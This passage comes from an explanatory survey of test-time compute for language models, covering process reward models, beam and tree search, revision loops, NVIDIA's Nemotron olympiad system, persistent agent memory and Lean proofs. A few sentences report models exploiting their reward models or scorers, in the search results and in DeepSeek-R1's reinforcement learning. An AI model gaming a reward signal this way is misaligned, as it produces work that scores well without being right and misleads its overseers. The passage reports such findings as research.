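The label measures how likely a particular model is to succeed from that point, not whether the step is correct. A wrong step gets a good label if the model later repairs it or guesses the answer, and a correct step gets 0 if the rest of the problem is too hard for the model to finish. The method also takes a lot of computation, since labelling ten steps with eight completions each requires 80 completions for one solution. And it works only on problems with known answers, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out.

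*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared scorers trained on labels from sampled completions, a language model judge, and human annotators. When choosing the best of eight finished solutions, the scorer trained on sampled completions had the highest average accuracy and the one trained on human labels had the lowest. The order was reversed on ProcessBench, which tests whether a scorer can find errors in individual steps, even though the human dataset was smaller (264,000 examples against 860,000). This fits the difference between the labels, since training on sampled completions teaches a scorer to recognise solutions that are likely to reach a correct answer, while training on human labels teaches it to recognise mistakes.

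Labels may also fail to carry over from one model to another. Snell and colleagues first trained a scorer for Google's PaLM 2 on PRM800K, whose solutions came from GPT-4. They found that even best-of-N could exploit the scorer's errors, so they switched to labels from PaLM 2's own completions.

### What search achieved in 2024

Snell and colleagues tested search on 500 MATH problems with budgets of up to 256 solutions per problem. Beam search clearly beat best-of-N with small budgets, but its advantage shrank with large ones, and it often fell behind. Lookahead search, which generates up to three further steps before scoring each candidate, generally did worst at a given budget. The searches probably over-optimised against the scorer. This sets in earlier than it does with finished answers because search applies the score at every step. Some of the solutions the searches favoured ended in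 repetitive, empty steps, and others were only one or two steps long.

The results varied with difficulty. The team sorted the problems into five groups by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest groups, more beam search lowered accuracy. On the next two, beam search consistently beat best-of-N, because the model rarely found the right path by chance and the scorer could guide it. On the hardest group, no method made much progress.

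Choosing the best method for each group nearly matched best-of-N with a quarter of the compute, for example 16 solutions instead of 64. But this comparison excludes the compute used to estimate each problem's difficulty. That took 2,048 attempts per problem, many times the compute saved. Using the scorer's ratings instead of known answers produced similar groups, but those ratings came from the same 2,048 attempts.

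### Drafting, criticising and revising

In a revision loop, a model writes a draft, the model or something else criticises it, and the model writes a new version with the draft and the criticism in its context. The criticism may contain outside information, such as the output of a failed test, or only the model's opinion of its own work.

Loops of the second kind often failed in earlier models. Snell and colleagues observe that simply prompting a model to correct its reasoning was largely ineffective. A bit of arithmetic shows what such a loop has to overcome. Let a be the share of drafts that are right, r the chance that a revision repairs a wrong draft, and u the chance that it spoils a right one. After one revision,

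accuracy = a × (1 − u) + (1 − a) × r,

which is an improvement only if a is below r ÷ (r + u). A model that repairs 20% of its wrong drafts and spoils 10% of its right ones gains from revision only while fewer than two thirds of its drafts are right. Outside feedback helps on both counts: a failed test points to the fault, and a passed test is a reason to leave the draft alone. Without it, the model has to find an error that it has just made and overlooked.

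Snell and colleagues trained PaLM 2 to revise its answers. They sampled 64 answers to each training problem, then built sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one, preferring wrong answers whose text resembled the right one. The trained model's accuracy rose gradually with each revision, even past the four drafts it had seen in training. But the training data had no examples of a right draft that should be left unchanged, and about 38% of the model's right answers turned wrong at the next revision. The researchers therefore used a vote or a verifier to choose the final answer from all the drafts, instead of always taking the last one.

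With that remedy, a chain of revisions narrowly beat the same number of independent attempts. The model did best on easy problems when the whole budget went into revision, since its first draft was usually close to correct. On harder problems, it did best with several separate chains, which gave it more than one starting idea.

Reasoning models seem to have reversed the overall result. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that independent attempts at mathematics and coding problems beat sequential ones for Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 and smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. It tested three explanations: that sequential sampling has no step for combining answers, that its contexts are longer, and that it explores fewer solutions. The lack of exploration mattered most. A model that can see its earlier answers tends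 to stay close to them.

### Search or a larger model?

A developer could also spend the extra compute on training a larger model. Snell and colleagues compared PaLM 2 with a model about 14 times its size, which gave a single answer to each question. For a fair comparison, both options must use the same total compute for pretraining and inference. If the larger model has M times as many parameters, the smaller one may multiply its inference compute by

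M + 3 × (M − 1) × (pretraining tokens ÷ inference tokens).

The factor of 3 reflects the greater compute needed per training token. With M = 14, a developer who expects to generate 0.16 inference tokens per pretraining token can give the small model about 258 times its usual inference compute. The multiple falls to 63 at 0.79 inference tokens per pretraining token and to 16 at 22, because the training compute saved by using the small model is spread over more answers.

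On easy and medium problems, and with light use, the small model with extra inference compute usually did better. With heavy use or hard problems, the larger model usually did. Extra inference compute helped very little on the hardest problems, so it could not replace pretraining there. The comparison covers one family of models on one benchmark, and the larger model did not use search or voting. The larger model also had more parameters but no more training data, while a developer would normally increase both.

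### Why DeepSeek gave up tree search, and work since

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists process reward models and tree search among its unsuccessful attempts. The DeepSeek team found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning. It was also hard to judge whether a step was right, because automatic labels weren't good enough and human labeling would not scale. During reinforcement learning, the model learned to exploit the reward model, and retraining the reward model took more compute and complicated the process.

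DeepSeek also had trouble with tree search, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, whereas a chess position has a limited number of legal moves. DeepSeek capped the number of continuations per node, but the search then tended to get stuck on solutions that were only locally good. The search also depended on a value model, which estimates how promising each partial solution is. AlphaGo got stronger because its value model improved round after round, and DeepSeek could not reproduce that with text.

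This failure is narrower than people often assume. Using search to improve the model repeatedly didn't work, but the same team reports that process reward models are useful for ranking finished answers and guiding search. They also report that tree search can improve answers at inference if a good value model already exists.

Work from 2026 mostly addresses how much computation search takes. Kim and colleagues compared tree search with beam search, using a process reward model and two language models from 2024. On MATH-500, tree search was 75.3% accurate with Llama-3.1-8B and 88.3% with Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 72.9% and 87.1% for beam search. Tree search also generated fewer tokens on average, but on a small number of problems it ran for a very long time.

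Their system stops a search when it finds a solution that scores above a set threshold, or when no open branch can reach that threshold. The second rule works because they score a solution by multiplying the scores of its steps. No step scores above 1, so adding steps can never raise the product. The strict form of this rule applied to only about 5% of MATH-500 problems, so they relaxed it to ignore branches whose first step scored badly. With both rules, the 99th-percentile waiting time fell by a factor of 1.49 on average. The relaxed rule carries the same risk as beam search, since it stops work on a problem if the scorer gives the right first step a low score.

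In *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had a controller model choose the method for each problem, including best-of-N, beam search and lookahead. A process reward model guided the work and picked among ten results. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 71.2% with one direct answer to 81.4%. Several fixed methods also reached 81.4%, including plain step-by-step reasoning with the reward model choosing among five results. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from making several attempts and selecting among them, while the controller removes the need to find the right method in advance. On the 2024 AIME, the adaptive system solved four of 30 problems, compared with three for the best fixed method. Its gains on MATH-500 were weakest at the highest difficulty level, where the reward model was least reliable.

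The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) names compute and score quality as the two main obstacles, and notes that automatic step labels still cover only narrow fields such as mathematics. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Bilal and colleagues used models that write long reasoning traces. Such models can already backtrack within a single attempt, so these gains may not carry over to them.

### The Nemotron system at the 2026 olympiad

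A much larger experiment searched over whole proofs without scoring individual steps. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the chip company NVIDIA that officially entered the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. The system wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical language, without a proof checker, other tools or internet access. It scored 30 points out of 42, one above the gold-medal threshold.

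The system uses three versions, or checkpoints, of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a mixture-of-experts model with 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active. One is the standard release. The team trained the second, SFT, to imitate about 415,000 examples of writing, refining and judging proofs, and the third, RL, by reinforcement learning on 9,597 proof problems. For each olympiad problem, the system works as follows:

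1. Generate. Each checkpoint writes 16 proofs for each of eight prompts, 384 in all. The prompts ask for different approaches, such as proving small lemmas first or hunting for counterexamples.
2. Verify. SFT and RL each judge every proof eight times, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps and 0 for one with a fatal error. The system accepts a proof only if all 16 judgments are 1.
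3. Refine. If it accepts none, it takes up to 16 of the highest-scoring proofs so far, attaches up to eight critiques to each, and has every checkpoint write four new versions, 192 in all. These go back to step 2, for at most eight rounds in total.
4. Select. The three checkpoints grade up to three finalists 48 times each on the olympiad's scale of 0 to 7, and the system submits the one with the highest average.

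If no proof passes, the system submits the highest-scoring one it has.

The system got full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. Problem 1 took 5.6 million tokens and problem 2 took 227 million, including verification. All four full-mark proofs were ready within 76 minutes of the start of their sessions. On problems 3 and 6, the system kept searching until the 4.5-hour limit and used roughly another 870 million tokens without finding anything it ranked higher. The whole run took 2.31 billion tokens. After the contest, the team let the system keep working on problem 6. It used another 610 million tokens and produced a proof that independent mathematicians unofficially graded at 4 out of 7, but its answer to problem 3 did not improve.

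The system's own scores had implied a total of about 32 points. After the contest, the team had a jury of three models from other companies (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) grade the proofs. The jury made the same error as the system on the same two problems. The team concludes that model-based verifiers miss some of the same flaws.

Because the full system is expensive, the team tested its parts on 30 other problems, worth 210 points, with that jury as the grader. The figures may therefore be somewhat generous. The first four rows count only problems with an accepted proof, and the last adds the best unaccepted proof for each of the others:

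| After | Standard | RL | SFT | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 34 | 47 | 70 | 91 |
| Round 2 | 72 | 82 | 98 | 160 |
| Round 4 | 114 | 137 | 126 | 167 |
| Round 8 | 145 | 152 | 147 | 167 |
| Round 8, best proof for every problem | 162 | 180 | 165 | 188 |

Refinement accounts for much of the score. The RL checkpoint alone went from 7 accepted problems to 12 when it refined its proofs once, with 128 new attempts per problem. In a separate test, 128 more attempts from scratch by the same checkpoint raised the number only from 13 to 14. The tests used different rules for accepting a proof, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that revising proofs in response to criticism helped more than starting over. The result also contrasts with earlier failures of self-correction. Here, all the models except the standard version had trained on proof writing, and each revision started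 from several independent critiques.

The combined system used more compute than the single checkpoints, so its lead in the table isn't a fair measure of the benefit of variety. The team therefore compared first rounds that used similar amounts of compute. With 128 RL attempts per problem, the top-ranked proofs earned 135 points. Doubling the RL attempts raised this to 139. Adding 64 SFT attempts instead, which used about the same number of tokens, raised it to 159, because SFT solved problems that RL did not.

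The strict acceptance rule also suits a search. In a sample of 300 proofs, it accepted only 1.1% of the wrong ones but rejected 81.3% of the right ones. These false rejections do less harm in a search than in a one-off check, because a rejected proof stays in the pool, where the system can refine it or submit it at the end, while a wrongly accepted one can end the search. Accepting a proof with 14 favourable judgments out of 16 would have raised the false acceptance rate to 17.0%.

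Several more elaborate methods did no better in the end. Sharing lessons between proofs of the same problem sped up the early rounds, but ended with accepted proofs for 42 of 51 problems, compared with 44 for the simpler method. Merging four different proofs into one solved 22 of 47 problems, the same number as refining proofs individually.

The most instructive failure was a filter that judged each first-round proof only three times and kept the best 32. The team traced proofs that were later accepted back to their first-round drafts and found that the filter would have discarded those drafts on 44% of the problems. Human experts checked 14 of the proofs that would have been lost, and 13 were fully correct. The pruning error in the dice example is evidently common in practice, and a flawed draft can be worth keeping even when it deserves its low score.

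### Dividing the work among parallel agents

Parallel agents can explore different branches of one search tree, try different approaches to the whole problem, or take different roles, such as writing and reviewing. The Nemotron system's agents try different approaches and take different roles.

Workers searching the same tree will choose the same branch if they rely on the same statistics. To prevent this, Kim and colleagues count unfinished visits as complete in the selection formula, which makes a branch less likely to be chosen while another worker is on it. Adding workers shortened waiting times, but less than proportionally, because early in the search the tree has few branches to divide among them. Accuracy varied slightly. On a busy server, extra workers can take capacity from other users. In one of four test settings, where most problems needed only a short search, the server handled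 a fifth fewer requests when workers were added.

*Test-Time Scaling of Divergent-Convergent Reasoning* (Wen, Chen et al., 2026) measured how much reviewers improve accuracy. A model wrote 25 solutions to a problem, then 25 separate reviewer calls read the solutions, looked for points where these disagreed, and each worked out an answer. With OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on the 2024 AIME, a single solution was right 74.3% of the time and a single reviewer 88.1%. The right answer held a majority among the solutions on 23 of the 30 problems and among the reviewers on 27, so reviewers can recover a right answer that a vote among the solutions would discard.

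In another version, eight reviewers worked in rounds, each reading the previous round's answers, until all eight agreed. Accuracy rose to 93.3% with an average of 36 calls per problem instead of 50. These reductions are in calls, not tokens, and a reviewer has to read many solutions before it writes anything. Agreement doesn't guarantee an answer is right, since eight copies of one model can make the same mistake.

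Reviewing solutions from several models helped the weak models but could hurt the strong one. When Llama-3.3-70B reviewed solutions from four different models instead of only its own, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 23.2% to 62.4%. That was still below the accuracy of a single attempt by gpt-oss-120b, which had supplied many of the right answers in the pool. When gpt-oss-120b reviewed the mixed solutions, its accuracy was 84.0%, about four points lower than when it reviewed its own, because wrong solutions from weaker models sometimes led it away from correct reasoning.

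## Memory that persists from one task to the next

A search can produce hundreds of drafts and critiques for one problem, but none of them help with the next problem unless the system saves them. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's behaviour depends only on its weights θ and its context c, and writes this as π(θ)(· | c), the probability of each possible output given both. The context ends with the session, so experience carries over only if a program puts it into a later session's context or training stores it in the weights.

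### The memory loop

Most systems with persistent memory use the context. *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the procedure. Tasks q(1), q(2) and so on arrive one at a time, and M(t) is the memory's content when task t arrives.

1. Retrieve the entries that seem relevant: C(t) = R(q(t), M(t)).
2. Act with those entries in context: y(t) ~ π(θ)(· | q(t), C(t)), where y(t) is the record of what the model did.
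3. Receive feedback from a test, a judge or the environment: r(t) = Eval(y(t), q(t)).
4. Extract something worth keeping and revise the memory: M(t+1) = Update(M(t), E(q(t), y(t), r(t))).

The weights θ stay fixed, so all the learning is in M. The designer chooses a retrieval rule R and an extraction rule E to maximize the total of r(t).

Retrieval usually goes by similarity. A small model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the system picks the entries whose numbers lie closest to the task's. But an entry on the right topic may still be no help. Wu and colleagues' system, U-Mem, therefore also estimates how useful each entry is, and ranks entries by

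(1 − λ) × similarity + λ × usefulness,

with λ set to 0.1. To learn the usefulness, it compares results with and without the retrieved entries and credits them with the difference. Without this comparison, a useless entry would look good whenever it happened to accompany an easy task. U-Mem also adds randomness to the estimates, more of it for new entries, so that the system tries them before it has evidence about them.

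On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, U-Mem built its memory from training questions and then answered 500 others. Accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, rose from 37.8% without memory to 52.4%. Ranking entries by similarity alone gave 47.8%. Retrieving three entries from each store gave the 52.4% result, while retrieving one gave 50.2% and ten gave 48.8%. A version that added entries but never merged or deleted any reached 49.2%.

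When the small model failed a training question, U-Mem got a correct solution from stronger models and drew lessons from comparing it with the failed attempt. Some of the gain could therefore come from the stronger models' knowledge. That share was probably small here, because lessons drawn only from successful attempts already gave 50.8%.

### What a system can store

Systems differ most in what they write in step 4:

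| What is stored | Cost of reading it | What it loses | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw records of actions and results | High, because records are long | Little, until old records no longer fit | Useful details get buried, and the agent copies old mistakes |
| Lessons in words | Low | The circumstances in which the lesson held | The agent applies a lesson where it doesn't fit |
| Skills or code | Low if the agent loads only what it needs | The reasons behind the procedure | The procedure is wrong, or the environment has changed |
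| Changes to the weights | None in the context | The source and often the exact details | Unrelated answers change too |

Raw records quickly fill a model's context. Mirtaheri and colleagues allowed about 76,000 tokens for past experience, which on tasks from one software project was enough for the records of only three to six of the 21 earlier tasks. Records also cost money each time the model reads them. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Supplying the interaction history raised the success rate from 21.6% to 40.8%, but also raised the cost from about $44 to $189. The paper's own system, StepLearn, which stores short rules instead, reached 84.0% for about $49.

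Stored skills range from written procedures to libraries of programs that an agent can run. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) tested how a skill's correctness affects an agent's success on 30 tasks from AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that agents operate through code. They had GPT-5.5 write pairs of skills for the same purpose, one with a correct rule and one with an incorrect rule. An agent succeeded on 23.0% of tasks with no skills, 40.0% with the correct ones and 20.0% with the incorrect ones. The sample is small and the results have no error estimates, but the gap between correct and incorrect skills is large.

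### One lesson and two later tasks

Wang and colleagues constructed an ALFWorld example in which a system uses records of earlier failures to write advice for a new task, then discards the advice afterwards. Suppose the system instead stores the advice as a lesson. An agent has to heat a potato and put it on the dining table, but it fails because it moves the potato to the table before heating it. A model reads the record and writes the lesson that an object should be heated before it is placed on the dining table. The next task is to heat an egg and put it on the dining table. The wording is similar, so the system retrieves the lesson. The agent picks up the egg, heats it in the microwave and puts it on the table, completing the task in six steps.

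The lesson applies only when the task asks for something hot, but it leaves out that condition. Suppose a third task is to cool a tomato and put it on the dining table. The wording is again similar, so the system retrieves the same lesson. The agent heats the tomato, then has to cool it, and puts it on the table several steps later than necessary. With a tight step limit, the agent would have failed.

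If the agent succeeds, the new record may do more damage than a record of failure would. It describes an agent that heated some food, put it on the table and reached its goal. A model that draws lessons from this record could easily conclude that food should always be heated first, and the success would now seem to support that conclusion.

A better lesson would begin "when the task asks for a hot object". But a single failure doesn't show which of its details mattered, and a short lesson has to leave some out.

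### Training a model to write the memory

Most systems simply prompt a model to write useful notes. Two well-known designs from 2025 work this way: Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps a set of notes that a model revises as it goes, and Agentic Context Engineering builds up a playbook of strategies. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Player to Master*, trained the note-writer instead. Their memory model, MemoPilot, reads the record e(t) of the latest game and its own previous notes, and writes new ones:

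m(t) = G(e(t), m(t−1)).

A separate model, the player, reads the notes before the next game. The player's weights never change.

Training uses the group method described earlier for DeepSeek-R1, but without dividing by the standard deviation. MemoPilot writes several parallel sequences of notes about the same opponent. The reward for each set of notes is the player's score in the next game, minus the group's average for that game. In poker, every member of the group gets the same cards, so a lucky deal doesn't make bad notes look good. Cai and colleagues also tried crediting notes with the scores of all later games, but this worked much worse, probably because chance affected those scores too much.

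They tested the system over five consecutive games against opponents that followed a set strategy. The rock-paper-scissors score is rounds won minus rounds lost in a match of six. The poker score is chips won or lost over two hands, with the players swapping seats and replaying the same cards. These are the averages per game, with Qwen2.5-14B as the player:

| What the player receives | Rock-paper-scissors | Poker |
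|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 | −1.36 |
| Full history of earlier games | 0.02 | −1.22 |
| Notes by the same model, untrained | 0.21 | −0.23 |
| Notes by DeepSeek-V3.2, untrained | 1.64 | −0.78 |
| Exact description of the opponent's strategy | 0.75 | −0.48 |
| Counter-strategy written by experienced players | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Notes by MemoPilot | 3.28 | 2.03 |

The exact description of the opponent was complete, but it helped less than MemoPilot's notes because the player needed to be told what to do. Most of the notes' advantage remained when another model reworded them, so it didn't depend on wording that only the two models understood.

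Games against opponents with a fixed weakness suit this kind of memory unusually well. The gains were smaller on StreamBench, where tasks about the same database or programming library arrive in sequence. MemoPilot raised accuracy, measured with up to four tries, from 69.5% to 73.5% on database questions and from 50.0% to 56.3% on programming questions. Untrained notes did not improve accuracy on either.

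Notes can also go out of date. In poker, MemoPilot's average fell from 2.03 to 1.21 when the opponent changed every two games, though this was still far better than playing without memory. Cai and colleagues describe a trade-off between updating the memory after every game, which makes it respond to noise, and waiting for more evidence, which delays its response to a real change.

### Context, weights or both

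Mirtaheri and colleagues made the most careful comparison of the two routes. They tested Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks from four environments: repairing one software project, managing files in AppWorld, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory, and correcting queries on one database. Within each environment, the agent worked through the tasks one after another, in five different orders. It made 16 attempts at each task, and the team scored these before letting the agent learn from them.

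For memory in context, the system replayed whole records of earlier attempts, without summaries or retrieval. For memory in the weights, it used reinforcement learning on the agent's own graded attempts. These are the success rates with the best rule for choosing records, which kept one successful attempt per task until the space ran out:

| Adaptation | Software | AppWorld | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
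|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Weights only | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Context only | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Both | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

Context gave the larger gain, perhaps because the agent could use a record on the next task, while training needs many attempts to change the agent's behaviour. The extra 2.2 points from adding weight updates are less certain, since both means have standard errors of more than a point. The evidence for combining context with weight updates is stronger under another rule, which also kept failed attempts. Under that rule, adding weight updates raised the mean from 43.5% to 49.8% and helped in all 20 combinations of environment and task order. Self-distillation, a different way of updating the weights, didn't reliably help.

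With records of earlier attempts in context, the agent almost stopped looking up documentation in AppWorld, because the records already showed how to call the apps. But it also skipped checks that the new task needed. On the last database task in one run, the agent always tested a query before submitting its answer when it had no memory, but never did when it had records in context.

In one AppWorld task, four roommates had to split a $119 electricity bill. In one attempt, the agent with records in context read the bill correctly but asked each roommate for $31.25, a quarter of $125, and submitted. The $125 may have come from another version of the task. In another attempt, an agent whose weights had also been updated requested the correct $29.75 and read the requests back before submitting. Across the environments, agents with both kinds of adaptation still did few lookups but checked their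 work more often. Mirtaheri and colleagues think the training corrected habits that the records had encouraged, though they didn't test whether the extra checks caused the extra successes.

### Storing facts in the weights

Updating a model's weights while it is in use is called test-time training. The agents in the last comparison learned ways of working from hundreds of graded attempts, but a user who mentions a fact once and expects the model to remember it provides much less data to train on.

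In *Beyond Perplexity*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with invented access codes. They gave three Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, a sentence containing a code and made one small training update on it. Then they removed the sentence and asked for the code. The update raised the probability the models assigned to the correct answer, which is the usual measure of success. But when the models had to write the answer, none of them produced the right code in any of 48 trials. This can happen because a correct answer can become more likely and still be less likely than a wrong one.

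With a stronger update, the smallest model recalled 35 of the 48 codes, and 26 when the question was reworded. But the update also damaged the rest of the model's behaviour, and its score on a test of whether unrelated answers stayed the same fell from 141 out of 144 to 14. When a second sentence replaced an old code with a new one, in all 72 cases the model with the small update gave neither code. With a plain text memory that overwrote the old entry, the answer contained only the new code in 68 of the 72 cases.

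Retrieval is a weak point of text memory. A simple keyword search found the right entry in all 48 easy cases, but it never ranked the right entry first in a harder version with reworded facts and decoys.

These experiments deliberately used a simple update, so better test-time training methods may improve on their results. Song and colleagues mainly object that many studies show that an update helps a model predict the next stretch of the same text, and others then cite these studies as evidence of memory. They argue that a study supporting that claim should remove the original text, then ask for the information directly, in different words and after a delay. It should also test corrections and unrelated answers, and compare the result with a text memory that received the same information.

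### How a wrong rule can outlive its deletion

The tomato example ended with a success that seemed to confirm a bad lesson. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. A stored rule shapes what the agent does, the system saves the record, and a model later draws a new rule from that record:

old rule → actions → stored record → new rule.

The new rule can contain the old error even if the model that writes it never sees the old rule. Deleting the old rule therefore isn't enough to remove the error, because the records made under its influence remain, as do any rules already drawn from them.

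They break the risk into three probabilities. Let q be the chance that the records used to write a new rule include some made under a flawed one. Let α be the chance that the new rule is then flawed as well, and η the chance that the system stores it. The chance of storing a flawed rule with a flawed ancestor is

q × α × η.

For example, if the three values are 50%, 40% and 50%, this happens in 10% of cases. Better maintenance can lower any of them, and a perfect filter would make η zero. The formula covers one step, so it doesn't show that errors multiply over time.

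Their remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps the records and throws away the rules. For each new task, the system retrieves similar records and may have a model write guidance from them, which it discards when the task ends. It chooses among four options: use the records as they are, describe what worked, outline a strategy, or list mistakes to avoid. The choice depends on how well each option has done on similar tasks. If the system has n such results, of which k used a given option, that option's score is

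average reward + 0.5 × √(ln n ÷ k).

The second term favours options with few trials. Writing guidance slightly reduces the reward, so the system does it only when the benefit seems to outweigh the reduction.

Wang and colleagues compared designs on household tasks in ALFWorld, online shopping in WebShop and school science in ScienceWorld, using three open models. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks. After each round, the team froze the memory and tested the agent on tasks outside the training set. These are the average success rates after the tenth round:

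| What persists | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Rules | 49.0% |
| Records and rules | 49.3% |
| Records | 53.5% |
| Records, with temporary guidance | 59.9% |

The title overstates the result a little, since every kind of memory beat no memory on average. But an agent with both records and rules did worse than one with records alone. Llama-4-Scout, the weakest of the three models, got worse in later rounds when it kept both, especially in ScienceWorld. It finished there at 7.2%, compared with 9.4% without memory and 20.0% with records alone. Anti-Persistence had the best final score in seven of the nine combinations of model and environment, though it didn't lead in every round. It needed about as many model calls per task as the other designs. A system that regularly deleted its least successful rules averaged only 46.7%, but it also retrieved and wrote rules differently, so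 this result doesn't isolate the effect of deletion.

The most direct test used the same kind of guidance and changed only whether the system kept it afterwards:

| Model and environment | Discarded | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

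Keeping the guidance lowered success every time, and did much more harm to the weaker model.

The evidence that errors pass from a rule to its descendants is weaker than the evidence that discarding rules helps. The team marked a rule as suspect if agents that retrieved it succeeded less often than agents that didn't. In most of the six settings they examined, rules descended from a suspect rule were more often suspect themselves, by as much as 55 percentage points. But hard tasks could produce the same pattern, because agents that retrieve a rule about a hard task will tend to fail more often, and so will agents that retrieve its descendants. The team doesn't report how many rules each group contained, and presents the finding only as an association.

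Another of their results suggests that wrong rules are only part of the problem. When GPT-5.5 screened new rules before storage, an agent that relied on stored rules improved from 38.7% to 46.0% on WebShop. But permanently adding the same screened rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%. Those rules were presumably better than average, so they may have done harm by being too general for the task or by competing with more specific guidance.

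### Keeping rules that pass a test

An agent that discards every rule also has to work out the good ones again each time. StepLearn is a compromise. After an informative step, such as an error message, a small model writes a rule with a condition, advice and a prediction of what should happen if the agent follows it. The agent can use the rule from the next step of the same task. The system also keeps a hidden second copy.

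In later tasks, whenever the agent happens to take the kind of action the hidden rule describes, the system records the rule's prediction before the action and compares it with the result. The task that produced the rule never counts as evidence for it, and each later task counts only once. By default, the system makes a rule available to future tasks once its prediction has held in at least two of the tasks that tested it and in at least 67% of those that gave a clear result. The system continues to monitor the rule and withdraws it if it proves unhelpful.

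Zhao and colleagues ran agents through the same tasks five times. With GPT-5-mini, their method, StepLearn, averaged 59.9% success on web-browsing tasks and 84.0% on ALFWorld, compared with 55.6% and 71.3% for EvoTest, the best competing method. When the team stopped StepLearn from withdrawing unhelpful knowledge, its ALFWorld average fell to 76.4%, with success dropping from 81.3% in the fourth round to 67.9% in the fifth. This was a single run, but it suggests that a memory can work well for several rounds before bad entries reduce performance.

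A rule can make correct predictions without being useful. The rule "open the search page" may correctly predict that the page will change, whether or not searching helps with the task. StepLearn's checks therefore catch rules that misdescribe the environment more reliably than rules that give accurate but unhelpful advice. Nobody has compared StepLearn directly with Anti-Persistence. Both use ALFWorld, but with different models, and StepLearn's agents attempted the same tasks repeatedly.

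### Telling learning from stored answers

An agent that does better on a task the second time may have learned something general, or it may just have stored the solution. Wu and colleagues give an unintended example. Their model kept failing a competition question about seating people on 16 chairs because it confused "no three in a row" with "no two in a row". U-Mem obtained a correct solution from a stronger model and stored a lesson about the confusion, and the model then solved the question. This shows that the lesson could be retrieved and that the model could follow it, but not that it would help with any other question.

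The standard remedy, used for their main results and by Wang and colleagues, is to build the agent's memory on one set of tasks, freeze it, and then test the agent on tasks it has never seen. Without freezing, the agent could learn from the early test tasks and do better on the later ones. Mirtaheri and colleagues instead score each task before the agent learns from it, which avoids testing the agent on tasks it has already learned from without setting any aside. Their method is also closer to actual use, where an agent has to perform while it learns. StreamBench and the newer Evo-Memory benchmark likewise present tasks as a sequence.

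When tasks repeat, an agent can reuse stored solutions only after the first attempt. StepLearn solved 85.1% of ALFWorld tasks on the first attempt with GPT-5-mini, so stored solutions to the same tasks can't explain its lead. Its success rate hardly changed over the next four rounds, so much of the advantage may come from learning within a task, or from other parts of the agent's design, rather than from memory that builds up over time. On the web tasks with a local Qwen model, however, success did rise, from 54.8% to 61.9%.

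Unseen tasks can still be close copies of earlier ones. The 21 AppWorld tasks in Mirtaheri and colleagues' comparison come from seven templates with three versions each, so a record of one version is an excellent guide to the next. Wu and colleagues found that U-Mem helped most on benchmarks whose test questions closely resembled the training questions.

A harder test is whether memory helps in a different environment. Mirtaheri and colleagues took the memories of agents that had finished adapting to one environment and gave them, unchanged, to the original model in another. The model repaired software more successfully with memory from each of the other three environments, but it did worse on AppWorld with memory from any other environment.

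## Proof checkers as verifiers

A wrong rule can stay in memory for a long time because a few successes are weak evidence that a rule is right. Mathematics offers much stronger evidence, because a proof checker can confirm every step of a formal proof. Most of the systems described below use a proof checker called Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean as addressing a problem of trust, since no mathematician can personally check every result.

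### How Lean checks a proof

In many programming languages, every value has a type, such as "whole number" or "text", and the compiler rejects a program that uses text where a number belongs. Lean treats mathematical statements as types too, and a proof of a statement is an expression of that type. For example, a proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. To check a proof, Lean only has to check that the expression has the right type, which a computer can do mechanically.

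Here is a complete theorem in three lines:

```
theorem swap (a b c : Nat) (h : a = b) : a + c = c + b := by
  rw [h]
  exact Nat.add_comm b c
```

The first line states that for any natural numbers a, b and c, if a = b then a + c = c + b. It also gives the assumption a = b the name h. The other two lines are tactics, commands that build the term step by step. The first tactic uses h to replace a with b, so the goal, meaning what remains to be proved, becomes b + c = c + b. The second tactic supplies the library theorem that the order of addition doesn't matter, which matches the goal exactly.

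Suppose a model writes `Nat.add_comm a c` in the last line instead. Lean marks that line and reports an error like this:

```
type mismatch
  Nat.add_comm a c
has type
  a + c = c + a
but is expected to have type
  b + c = c + b
```

If the model leaves out the last line, Lean prints the unsolved goal and the assumptions that are available for proving it.

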